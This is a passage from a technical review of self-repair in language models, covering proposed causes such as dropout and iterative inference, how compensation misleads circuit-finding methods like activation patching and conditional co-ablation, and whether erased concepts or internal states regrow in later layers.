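Whether this resembles losing a whole head depends on where the dropout acts. If it independently zeroes each of the 64 numbers that a GPT-2 Small head computes, all 64 will practically never be zeroed together. But if it acts on attention weights, a head that puts nearly all its weight on "Mary" loses most of its output one time in ten, and all three name movers would lose "Mary" together about one time in a thousand. The model would then get a lot of training with one name mover lost and a little with all three lost.

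Self-repair can occur without dropout. McGrath and colleagues found it in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, and it also occurs in the Pythia models, also trained without dropout, on the name task that prompted the dropout hypothesis. McGrath and colleagues say that they disproved the hypothesis, but dropout could still have increased the repair in GPT-2 Small or helped to produce its particular backup heads.

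Liu and colleagues tested this by training the same models with and without dropout, using BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia. The models trained without dropout performed better. The BERT models trained without it were also easier to edit with MEND, which changes the weights to replace one fact with another. There was no significant difference with ReFT, which changes internal activations instead.

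Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so that changing one leaves the others in place. That would be redundancy rather than self-repair. They did not measure self-repair, but they released their models, so others could test for it.

Dropout may even discourage some kinds of coupling. The cancellation between neighbouring layers is missing from GPT-2 and Phi, and Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link this to the dropout in both designs. This is plausible because dropout randomly deletes parts of any correction a layer writes. McDougall and colleagues found the opposite pattern for copy suppression, which is weaker in Pythia than in GPT-2. However, Pythia also differs from GPT-2 in using separate matrices to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so dropout may not be the reason.

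### Natural dropout

McGrath and colleagues offer another possibility, which they call natural dropout. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component, a network that tolerates such failures would do better during training, even if the tolerance is useless afterwards. They stress that this is conjecture.

Training might produce compensation if its own updates sometimes damage components. For example, an unlucky update might damage a head that copies names. The loss would rise, and the next updates would train a later head to copy names too. The first head could then recover, leaving the later one as a backup. For this to explain self-repair, such failures would have to be fairly common, and the later head would have to keep its ability once the model no longer needed it.

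No published experiment appears to have tested this. The closest is in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (Lee, 2026). Lee trained 1,024 small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. At many points in training, Lee copied each network and disturbed the weights of one layer in the copy, typically by about a tenth of their overall size. Lee then trained the copy and the original side by side and compared the weights of their other layers.

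Early in training, the other layers responded weakly, and their distance from the disturbed layer had no consistent effect on how much they responded. Late in training, the neighbouring layers responded most in almost every network. If language models behave similarly, a component that broke during training would mostly cause changes in the layers next to it.

Lee's results give less support to the idea that training damages components in the first place. Lee trained half of the networks with an optimizer that adds random noise to every update. Their accuracy on the training examples collapsed from 100% to about 20% every few thousand steps, then recovered within a few hundred. The other half used AdamW, the standard optimizer for large language models, and never collapsed unless Lee disturbed them. A single component might still fail without causing a collapse, and failures may be more common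 in language models. Lee's networks also had only five layers and no residual stream, so they are poorly suited to studying self-repair itself.

### A running guess that each layer improves

Rushing and Nanda favour an explanation that doesn't require damage during training. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the final answer, which many components adjust to reduce the remaining error. Normally an early head copies the name. If it fails, the stream still contains the information that a name is needed, and a later head with the same ability can respond to it.

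A simple calculation shows how much repair this could produce. Suppose that each layer closes a fraction k of the gap between the current guess and the right value. If an ablation moves the guess away from that value, each later layer shrinks the extra error to (1 − k) times its previous size. After n layers, the share of the loss that they have made up is

share repaired = 1 − (1 − k)ⁿ

If each later layer repairs a fraction k = 0.2 of the remaining loss, five layers repair 67% of the original loss and ten repair 89%. No layer has to detect the damage, because each follows the same rule whether or not there is any.

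This hypothesis predicts that repair should weaken towards the end of the network, which fits the Chinchilla model, where compensation was strongest at the middle layers. It fits the Pythia models less well, because the largest has more layers than the smallest but repaired much less. The hypothesis could still hold if each layer of a deeper model closes a smaller share of the gap.

Rushing and Nanda's most direct evidence comes from "self-repressing" heads. They recorded a head's output, added it to the residual stream before that head, and ran the model again. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, and the drop was roughly proportional to the amount added when they tried one, three and five times the normal output. A head that responded only to the need for a task would have contributed the same amount each time.

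Some heads are self-repressing, meaning they contribute less after reading their own output, as expected if a head stops once its output is present. Others contribute more, and some do a mixture of both. Rushing and Nanda don't report how common each type is, so self-repressing heads may be a small minority.

Researchers also ran GPT-2 Small on more varied text and found the backup heads copying names there too, so the heads are idle only on the kind of sentence used in the earlier tests. If the backup heads do useful work on other text, that would explain why gradient descent maintains them, and their parameters aren't wasted.

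In another experiment, Rushing and Nanda took the residual stream that the name movers read and gave it directly to the backup heads, which then began copying names. Both groups evidently respond to some of the same information. But the transfer has the same effect as zero ablating everything between the two points, including the name movers, so the experiment shows again that backups respond to a removal and provides only weak evidence about why they do.

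An older result also suggests gradual refinement. *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping* (2020) compared the input and output of each layer of BERT during pretraining. In a version that normalises each component's input, as GPT-2 does, the upper layers' outputs became very similar to their inputs. The paper interprets this as several layers refining the same estimate. However, the similarity could also mean that these layers do very little, so it isn't enough to show that they are correcting errors.

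Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that models don't seem to compensate for losing induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token, which is evidence against their hypothesis. The S-inhibition heads are another problem because they perform an intermediate step, supplying the name movers in layers 9 and 10 with information about which name to avoid. If they fail, a head in layer 11 runs too late to supply this information. A running guess can explain why later layers repair a missing contribution to the answer, but it doesn't explain much about the repair of intermediate steps.

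### Penalties for overconfidence

Suppressing a prediction can also be useful in an intact model. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Raising the top prediction from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.095 if the prediction is right, but raises it by 2.30 if the prediction is wrong, because every alternative has become about ten times less likely. The extra confidence lowers the average loss only if the prediction is right more than 96% of the time.

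A model benefits from components that weaken overconfident predictions. If these components weaken strong predictions more than weak ones, self-repair follows as a side effect, even if nothing failed during training.

McDougall and colleagues tested the effect of GPT-2 Small's heads on confidence. Most heads concentrate the model's probability on fewer tokens, but the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 spread it out. The team also measured overconfidence, the extent to which the model's stated probabilities exceed how often it is right. Most heads increase it, while 10.7 reduces it more than any other. (Their text also mentions that removing 10.7 makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this and may be a slip.)

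They do not conclude that this is why the negative heads form. One alternative is that earlier heads learn to copy words too readily, and the negative heads learn to correct them. Another is that models such as GPT-2 tend to predict the current token again because they use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them, and the negative heads might form to prevent that. This second explanation can't account for similar heads in models with two separate matrices.

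These ideas are hard to separate from a finished model alone, since stopping a wrong copy also reduces overconfidence. Removing head 10.7's direct effect helps on almost as many tokens as it hurts, and about half of the head's benefit comes from 5% of tokens. When McDougall and colleagues sampled from that 5%, 80% of the cases were copy suppression. They warn that a head may form for one reason and later become useful for another, and suggest checking versions of a model saved around the time the negative heads first appear, to see whether copying or overconfidence came first.

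The counterweights in the true-or-false task fit this kind of explanation, because they oppose the verdict in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues found the same responses in versions of the four models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so the couplings must come from pretraining. The study doesn't settle why pretraining produces these couplings, and nobody has tested whether the neurons improve calibration.

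Calibration can explain only the repair that comes from weaker suppression, such as the 39% due to copy suppression on the name task. Iterative inference is the better candidate for explaining the backup heads.

### Many short paths

A residual stream also gives information many routes through a network. Each route either goes through a given component or skips it, so a network with three components has 2³ = 8 routes from input to output, and removing one component leaves four. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Veit and others, who found that residual networks for classifying images behave like ensembles of shallower networks. Most of the routes that mattered were short, and layers often didn't depend on each other.

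Lad and colleagues suspect that gradient descent builds similar ensembles in language models, which would explain why skipping a layer often does little harm. They cite self-repair as support. But a strict ensemble would account only for redundancy, because the surviving routes would contribute no more after a removal than before it.

Rescaling by the final normalisation can increase what the surviving routes contribute. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally, but then found that part of the repair was a side effect of this rescaling. They suspect that other cases may also be uninteresting consequences of putting a model into a state it never reaches in normal use.

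*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ordinary ablations in an image model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the removed block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content rather than the size of the disturbance, which suggests that it isn't just a reaction to any large disturbance. Since this model doesn't predict words, an explanation based on copying words can't cover every case.

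McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as another possible cause. This is the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Later components might be removing interference from earlier ones, and have less to remove after an ablation. The team doesn't develop this suggestion.

### Training a model to compensate less

If training causes self-repair, changing the training should change how much occurs. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tried to reduce self-repair in a six-layer model. Ordinary training scores only the prediction made after the last layer. Kerce also scored a prediction made from each earlier layer, to reduce the errors left for later layers to correct. A control model had the same unusual architecture but only ordinary training.

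Kerce then zeroed pairs of attention heads in both models and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

| Task | Test cases | With per-layer training | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a word's capitalisation | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Matching a pronoun's gender | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Pronoun puzzles that need world knowledge | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

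Removing heads had a larger effect in the model with per-layer training, and Kerce concludes that this model compensates less. But the ratio of 23 is fragile. On the pronoun puzzles, removing the heads helped slightly, by an average of 1.15 points over 50 cases. The effect varied so much between cases (a standard deviation of 6.32 points) that this average is hard to distinguish from zero.

The larger problem is that these numbers are total effects. The heads might contribute more to the answer in the model with per-layer training, in which case removing them would do more damage even if both models compensated equally. The heads were also all in the last layer, so only that layer's MLP and the final normalisation could have responded in either model. The experiment shows that training can change how much a model depends on particular heads, but a test of whether it changes self-repair would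 need to measure the heads' direct effects as well and remove heads from earlier layers.

Nobody appears to have tracked how self-repair develops during training. The Pythia developers released saved versions of each model from throughout its training, so researchers could check whether backups appear together with the heads they back up or only later. The iterative inference hypothesis is compatible with either order, but the natural dropout hypothesis predicts that some heads fail temporarily before their backups develop.

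## How does compensation mislead the search for responsible components?

In interpretability, a circuit is a set of components that together carry out a particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name in the sentence about the drink. Researchers usually look for circuits by disturbing one component at a time:

1. They choose a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer.
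2. They run the clean prompt with one component's output replaced by its output on the corrupted prompt. This is activation patching, a form of resample ablation.
3. They record how far the logit margin falls, then repeat the test for every other component.
4. They keep the components with the largest effects and ablate everything else, to check that the circuit works by itself.

Self-repair causes two errors in the third step, which can lead the search to discard both the primary component and its backup. The primary looks unimportant because later components make up for its loss. The backup also looks unimportant because removing it has little or no effect while the primary is in place.

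When Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 Small's three name movers and eight backups one at a time, the drops in the margin added up to 0.67. Removing all eleven together lowered the margin by 1.30, nearly twice as much.

### When either component is enough

Suppose a model prefers the right answer by a margin of 3 if a signal arrives from head A, head B or both, and has no preference if neither signal arrives. Removing either head alone leaves the margin at 3, but removing both reduces it to 0. The table compares this case with two other ways of combining the heads.

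| How the heads combine | Both present | One removed | Both removed | Loss from removing one | Gain from restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Both are needed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Their effects add | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call these arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates, and use them to distinguish two standards for a good circuit. A faithful circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. A complete circuit includes every path that contributes to the behaviour, so removing the circuit from the model should destroy that behaviour.

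In the either/or case, a circuit containing only A is faithful, because A is enough to produce the margin of 3. But it is incomplete, because the full model still has a margin of 3 without A. Researchers' preference for small circuits makes this worse, because B seems unnecessary once A is in the circuit. A search could equally keep B and drop A, and Chen and colleagues point out that incomplete methods can return different circuits on different runs.

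### Does partial repair leave enough signal?

Rushing and Nanda think the problem is less serious than it sounds, because finding a circuit only requires deciding which components matter, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Suppose three heads contribute 3, 0.5 and 0.05 to the right token's logit. If the network makes up 70% of the first head's contribution and none of the others', removing the first head still lowers the logit by 0.9, more than removing either of the others.

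They also identify where this fails. In some narrow tasks, repair can be complete or even overcorrect. Partial repair can also put a borderline component on the wrong side of the cutoff if the network compensates for some components more than others. In the example, 89% repair, the figure for GPT-2 Small's name movers as a group, would reduce the first head's measured effect to 0.33, below the second head's.

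Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by patching them one at a time on the name task. Name mover 9.9 came 12th, with an effect of 0.294. That is low for a head that does so much, but its rank would still place it in a circuit of 26 heads, the size of the one Wang's team described. The four backups that most resemble name movers ranked lower, between 15th and 128th. So Rushing and Nanda's argument works better for primary components than for backups.

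### Correcting the gradients

Patching every component separately is also slow. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model reading 1,024 tokens, and each would need its own run. A faster method, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (corrupted output − clean output) · gradient

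The gradient is the rate at which the model's score changes as the component's output changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough for all components together.

Under self-repair, a component's direct effect and its effect through later components have opposite signs, so a small error in a gradient-based estimate of either one can cause a large error in the estimated total. Suppose that patching a head directly lowers the logit by 1.00 and later layers raise it by 0.95, for a total effect of −0.05. If the gradient overestimates the compensation by 5%, the estimated total is −0.0025, which is 20 times too small.

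Kramár and colleagues' correction, GradDrop, is part of an improved method called AtP\*. It repeats the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the estimates. Suppose the model in the example has ten layers and one of them does all the compensating. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.0025. GradDrop divides the sum by nine, so the head scores 0.11. That is high enough for the head to be noticed, though still far below its direct effect.

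Two of the neurons that GradDrop recovered in Pythia 12B had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. However, Kramár and colleagues judged their estimates by how well they matched activation patching, which itself underestimates components that others compensate for. They acknowledge this and say only that GradDrop is likely to reduce the problem to some degree. GradDrop also helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the near-cancellation between direct and indirect effects tends to occur on particular prompts.

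Edin and colleagues correct for compensation inside an attention head, where two positions with the same information can stand in for each other. The gradient for the attention score of position j is

s_j × Σ s_k(g_j − g_k)

where s is a position's attention weight, g is how much the answer's logit depends on that weight, and the sum covers all other positions k. Suppose two mentions of "Mary" each have a weight of 0.495 and a g of 1, and an irrelevant word has a weight of 0.01 and a g of 0. The two mentions cancel out in the sum, so the gradient for the first is only 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005. Yet the head gets half its information from that position.

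One solution is to recompute the attention weights during the backward pass with a higher softmax temperature, which makes the weights more even. At a temperature of 2, the weights become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07, and the same formula gives 0.03. The model's predictions don't change, because the new weights are used only to calculate the gradient.

The full method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), also freezes the normalisation scale, which removes the compensation that comes from rescaling. Edin and colleagues tested it on a benchmark that scores how much of a model's performance the selected circuits preserve. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier gradient method and 0.27 for random selection. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, GIM scored 2.24, close to the 2.30 for patching every connection separately. The temperature correction assumes that a disturbance always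 reaches all the interchangeable positions together, which Edin and colleagues call naive because some disturbances reach only one.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared gradient rankings of components with the effects of ablating them, in models trained on two simple tasks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.72 for reversing a sequence but only 0.27 for sorting one. The gradients overestimated the importance of components in early layers and underestimated that of some in late layers.

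Ye calls the overvalued components "bloats" because removing any one of them did little harm. However, removing them together did 14 times as much damage as the individual results predicted. Single ablations may therefore have understated these components' importance, and the gradient estimates may have been partly right. When components are redundant, ablating them one at a time is a poor way to judge the accuracy of a faster method.

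### Restoring components as well as removing them

Researchers can use activation patching in two directions. They can put one component's corrupted output into a clean run (noising), which tests what the model loses without that component, or put its clean output into a corrupted run (denoising), which tests what the component can restore by itself.

Noising misses pairs in which either member is enough (OR gates), and denoising misses pairs in which both are needed (AND gates), as the last two columns of the table show. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and compare the connections they find. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both are additive. The two searches need matching cutoffs, or some additive connections end up in the wrong group.

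Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the disagreement between the two tests directly:

interaction = loss from removing − gain from restoring

The interaction is the loss from removing a head minus the gain from restoring it. It is −3 for the either/or pair, +3 when both heads are needed, and 0 when their effects add. For name mover 9.9, restoring the head raises the margin by 2.575 but removing it lowers the margin by only 0.294, so the interaction is −2.281. This head ranks first among the 144 when they are ranked by the effect of restoring them.

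Switching entirely to denoising would miss other parts of the circuit. Nine heads in GPT-2 Small help detect that "John" occurs twice, and noising ranks all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them that high. The corrupted prompts contain three different names, so restoring one of these heads doesn't help unless the heads that use its output are also working.

Denoising also can't reveal a backup that writes little until something else fails, because it inserts the output that the component had in the intact model. The results for GPT-2 Small fit this. Denoising ranks the four backups most like name movers between 4th and 12th, but three of them were already contributing, with about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Head 10.2 behaves more like a true backup, since the loss from removing it grows from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers are gone, but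 restoring it to a corrupted run adds only about 0.12.

Interactions also affect the check at the end of a search, which ablates everything outside the circuit. Ablating the 118 heads outside the 26-head circuit lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated, so no single number for the importance of those heads would be right in both cases.

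The choice of corrupted prompt affects how serious the problem looks. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names to make the corrupted prompt, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 Small's heads similarly, with a correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. Some benchmarks avoid the problem because they use small transformers compiled from hand-written programs. In 99 of 129 such programs, every interaction was essentially zero, so a search method could do well on them without handling self-repair.

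### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues look for backups by asking which components become more important after a known part of the circuit is gone. They call the method conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and the method scores every other head u:

score of u = E(effect of removing u when S is already gone) − E(effect of removing u from the intact model)

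An effect here is the change in the logits of all tokens, and E measures its size. For each prompt, the method computes the variance of these changes, weighting each token by the probability the intact model gave it, and E is the average over prompts. Changes to tokens the intact model was unlikely to choose therefore count for little.

For example, suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2. Removing a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.1, so the weighted variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.0016. After the name movers are removed, removing the same head lowers the logit by 0.5, and the variance is 0.04. The head's score is the difference, 0.0384. A head whose removal has the same effect in both states scores zero, even if that effect is large.

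The method doesn't require the right answer or gradients. On the name task, it tests each of the 141 remaining heads twice.

The case for comparing two states rests on Gong and colleagues' proof that a backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in the intact model. The proof uses a model whose logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q)b] × w

In this formula, q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone, b is the backup's activation, and w is the push towards the answer. In the intact model both q and b are 1. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so removing the backup has no effect and the gradient with respect to b is zero. A third component, n, also has an activation of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula, so removing it has no effect either. Once q is 0, the bracket equals b, and the answer depends entirely on the backup.

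### How well does it find the known backups?

Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by how often it places a known backup above another head. This measure, called ROC-AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Ranking method | Model states used | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one head at a time | Intact | 0.603 |
| GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Removing one head at a time | Name movers gone | 0.758 |
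| GradDrop | Difference between the two | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Difference between the two | 0.941 |

The difference between 0.665 and 0.941 is the main result, but most of it comes from comparing two states rather than from this particular score, since GradDrop does almost as well with the same comparison. An ROC-AUC of 0.941 also overstates the quality of the list a researcher would get. Only eight of the 141 heads are known backups, and the method's top eight include four of them.

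In GPT-2 Small, researchers can also rank the backup heads highly without removing anything. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers scores 0.93, and ranking them by how much attention they pay to the correct name scores 0.96. The first method requires knowing which heads are the name movers, and the second requires knowing what name movers do.

The method fails when it is given the wrong primary set. The matched sets of three other heads described earlier gave an ROC-AUC of only 0.40. The method is less sensitive to missing heads than to wrongly included ones. A single name mover gives 0.94, while adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowers the figure to 0.74.

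The primary components are also hard to find by ablation. As Kramár and colleagues note, direct effects take little compute to calculate for every component. However, they identify only the components that write the answer themselves.

### Completing the circuit

Finding backups should make a circuit respond to damage as the full model does. Gong and colleagues measure any mismatch as

incompleteness = |loss in the full model − loss in the circuit|

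where each loss is the fall in the margin when the name movers are removed. If the full model loses 0.3 and the circuit loses 0.8, the incompleteness is 0.5.

A circuit without the backup heads had an incompleteness of 0.47. Adding the method's top eight heads reduced it to 0.24, whereas adding eight random heads resulted in 0.50. The circuit with the eight known backup heads scored 0.30, so the method's heads did slightly better.

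However, a low score doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones. Ranking heads only by their importance after the removal gave the best score, 0.18, even though its top eight included just one known backup. Gong and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They removed the name movers along with each method's selected heads, and compared the margin on each prompt with the margin after removing the name movers and the known backups. The average difference was 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.71 for the ranking that scored 0.18, and 1.24 for random heads. Gong and colleagues describe 0.99 as a close match, but it is only moderately better than the result for random heads.

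### Weaker results elsewhere

No other circuit has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues needed a different standard to test the method more widely. They removed a group of heads from GPT-2 Small, froze each remaining head in turn, and measured how much further performance fell. The further it fell, the more that head had been contributing to the repair.

The 12 tests covered four kinds of heads and three forms of prompt. The rank correlation between the method's scores and the measured repair was positive in 11 tests, but the mean was only +0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201). The correlation was highest for name movers (0.204) and almost zero for heads that detect repeated tokens (0.030). The scores therefore contain some information about repair in general, but far too little to identify particular components reliably.

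The team also tested eight other models on repeating a random sequence. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, along with ten more heads chosen by each method. In all eight models, removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random ones. Averaged over model families, it did 6.70 times as much damage as random removal, compared with 6.86 times for GradDrop and 4.20 times for choosing heads by removing them one at a time from the intact model.

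One model, Qwen2.5-7B, accounts for much of that advantage, with a ratio of 22.46. Without it, the average falls to 3.55, compared with 4.41 for single ablation. The task may also be a poor test of a method for finding backups, because Rushing and Nanda informally observed that models don't seem to repair the loss of induction heads.

### Who is responsible when a backup would have acted?

Ablation can fail to distinguish between what philosophers call overdetermination and preemption. In overdetermination, several causes act, and each would have been enough to produce the effect. Edin and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would have killed him. In preemption, one cause acts, and another would have acted in its absence. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) classifies backup heads and the Hydra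 effect as preemption.

The simplest test of causation is whether the effect would still have happened without the supposed cause. By this test, neither soldier is a cause. The test also fails for preemption, which *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) illustrates with a diagram of neurons named after military ranks. The general makes the private fire, but if the general didn't fire, the major would make the private fire as a backup.

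Joseph Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality uses a more flexible test, which considers interventions that leave some chosen set of variables undisturbed (*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, 2017). In Halpern's 2015 version, an event is a cause if changing it, while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, would have prevented the effect. The cause must also contain nothing unnecessary. For the soldiers, neither shot alone is the cause, because the other shot would still have killed the prisoner. The two shots together are the cause, and each is part of it.

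Freezing a component in a language model means keeping it at its actual value. If everything except the removed heads is frozen, the test measures their direct effect. The name movers contribute 2.52 to GPT-2 Small's margin of 2.57, so removing them leaves a margin of 0.05, and the model is almost undecided between "Mary" and "John". The backups contribute 0.57, so removing them leaves a margin of 2.00. By this test the name movers are responsible for the answer, although the backups were already adding a little.

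The result depends on which components are frozen. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze only the eight known backups, the margin was still about 1.72, because other components could compensate. Freezing everything prevents this compensation but also hides the effect of any head that works through others. The S-inhibition heads, for example, help by directing the name movers' attention away from "John". To measure their contribution, a researcher would have to know which components compensate and freeze only those, leaving the name movers free to respond.

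Explaining why the intact model preferred "Mary" is also different from identifying what must be removed to eliminate that preference. The name movers account for most of the preference in the intact model, but removing them and all eight backups still leaves a margin of 1.27 in favour of "Mary".

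## Can a model also recover from erased internal states, corrupted input or steering?

Researchers measure self-repair by removing a component and measuring the effect on the logit of one token. They have also left every component in place and instead erased information from the residual stream, corrupted the prompt, or steered the model off topic while it was writing. In all three cases, the model sometimes ends up close to where it would have been without the intervention.

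Despite this similarity, the underlying processes may differ. Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, but a model that writes several sentences can also recover across passes. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so later passes can respond to a mistake in the earlier text. A single pass can't respond to its own output, because it produces none until the last layer has run.

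### A difference that grows back

One of the most complete recoveries comes from research on merged models. To merge models, researchers train two copies of a base model on different tasks, then add both sets of weight changes to the base model. The merged model can often do both tasks. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, merged versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model, to study how the two sets of changes interfere with each other.

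Zhu ran each prompt through the base model, the two single-task versions and the merged model. If the two changes didn't interact, the merged model's residual stream would equal the base model's stream plus the two separate shifts. Anything beyond that is called the cross-term. For a merge of coding and safety training, it is

cross-term = merged − coding − safety + base

where each word stands for that model's residual stream at the same layer. Suppose that, along one direction, the base model's value is 10, the coding version's is 12 and the safety version's is 13. Adding the two shifts to the base predicts 15. If the merged model's value is 16, the cross-term is 1.

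Zhu erased the cross-term at one layer (in this example, changing 16 to 15) and let the merged model finish its forward pass. The recovery ratio is the length of the cross-term at the end of the network divided by its length there in an undisturbed run. Zhu predicted a ratio between 0.3 and 0.95 for an erasure at depth 8, but it was 0.99. The new cross-term pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The ratio was 1.00 for an erasure at depth 3, 0.94 at depth 14 and 0.84 at depth 20.

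The cross-term grows back because the erasure removes only what has built up so far. Both shifts are still in the stream, and the remaining layers still have the merged weights. These layers respond to the two shifts together differently from the sum of their responses to each one alone, so they generate the cross-term again. Each layer generates roughly 31% of the cross-term it passes on, and the rest comes from earlier layers.

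A late erasure lasts longer because fewer layers remain to rebuild the cross-term. Zhu also measured interference in the output, as the distance between the merged model's predictions and those expected from adding the two shifts. Erasing the cross-term at depth 3 or 8 barely changed this interference. Erasing it at depth 25 removed 56% of the interference between coding and safety training, but slightly increased interference in a merge of coding and maths.

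The later layers did not restore what Zhu had removed, even though a ratio of 0.99 suggests nearly perfect repair. In a separate experiment, Zhu disturbed the stream at depth 8, 14 or 20 and tracked the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. By the end of the network, the gap was 1.1 to 3.1 times as large as the original disturbance. It usually shrank relative to the stream, but only because the stream had grown.

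These results are compatible because the cross-term also grows. For an erasure at depth 8, the reported ratio and cosine similarity imply a final gap of about a sixth of the cross-term's final length. This gap is still longer than the piece Zhu erased. The cross-term was small at depth 8, and erasing it there made little difference to its final length.

This is therefore not self-repair in the usual sense. Zhu expected the network to correct a disturbance along the cross-term more strongly than other disturbances, but random disturbances faded about twice as fast. The regrowth does resemble self-repair in that later layers can still get the relevant information by another route. But those layers mostly seem to be doing what they would have done anyway, and they rebuild interference, which has no obvious benefit for the model.

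### Concepts that return after erasure

Researchers also erase concepts from a model's activations to find out whether the model uses them. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from one layer of the language model BERT. It then trained a new classifier, called a probe, on each later layer to test whether the information was available there.

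Probe accuracy mostly recovered. When the removal was in one of the first seven layers, later probes came within 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points of their usual accuracy. Removals in the upper layers were harder to recover from, as with Zhu's late erasures. There were also exceptions among the early layers, and in one set-up a removal at the second layer kept the accuracy of all later probes between 32.7% and 42.1%.

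The removal method, INLP, may have left some of the information in place. It repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the concept and deletes the directions the classifier uses. *LEACE* (2023) ran INLP on BERT and found that after 20 rounds, which removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also found INLP imprecise. In two of its three tests, deleting random directions affected the model's main task more than INLP did.

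LEACE, the method the 2023 paper is named after, removes a concept in one step. The paper proves that linear classifiers can't detect a concept if and only if every class has the same average vector. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For parts of speech in BERT, this removes 17 dimensions.

Information can remain even when the class averages are equal. Suppose two entries of the vector are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for nouns and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for verbs, with each pair equally common within its class. Both classes average (0, 0), and a linear classifier can't separate them. But if a later layer adds the two entries and drops the sign, it gets 2 for every noun and 0 for every verb, which a linear classifier can separate.

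*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a numerical quantity from the output of an early block. One attention layer later, a linear decoder could read the quantity nearly as well as without the erasure. The model was not a language model, and the study doesn't establish whether it recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one.

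To keep a concept out of the whole network, *LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer:

1. Fit an eraser to the first layer's activations and apply it.
2. Run the next layer on the erased activations.
3. Fit a new eraser to the result, apply it, and continue to the end of the network.

The erasers have to be fitted in this order because each erasure changes the activations in every later layer. An eraser fitted to the unmodified model might miss the concept if it returns in a different form.

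Scrubbing part-of-speech information raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random dimensions left the loss at 0.69. In Pythia 12B, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 achieved by ignoring the context and predicting tokens from their overall frequency.

By contrast, erasing part-of-speech information from a single layer of BERT had only a mild effect before layer 8. Later layers may have restored the information, or BERT may make little use of it until late in the network. *LEACE* concludes that the effect on BERT's predictions is concentrated in layer 11, which fits the second explanation. The two experiments used different kinds of models, so comparing them doesn't settle the question.

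Researchers studying regrowth also need to check that the erasure worked. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed directions associated with the language of a text and then trained new classifiers on the same layer's activations. These classifiers could still identify the language, although no later layer had processed the edited activations, so the removal was incomplete. A researcher who tested only later layers could easily have mistaken the remaining information for recovery.

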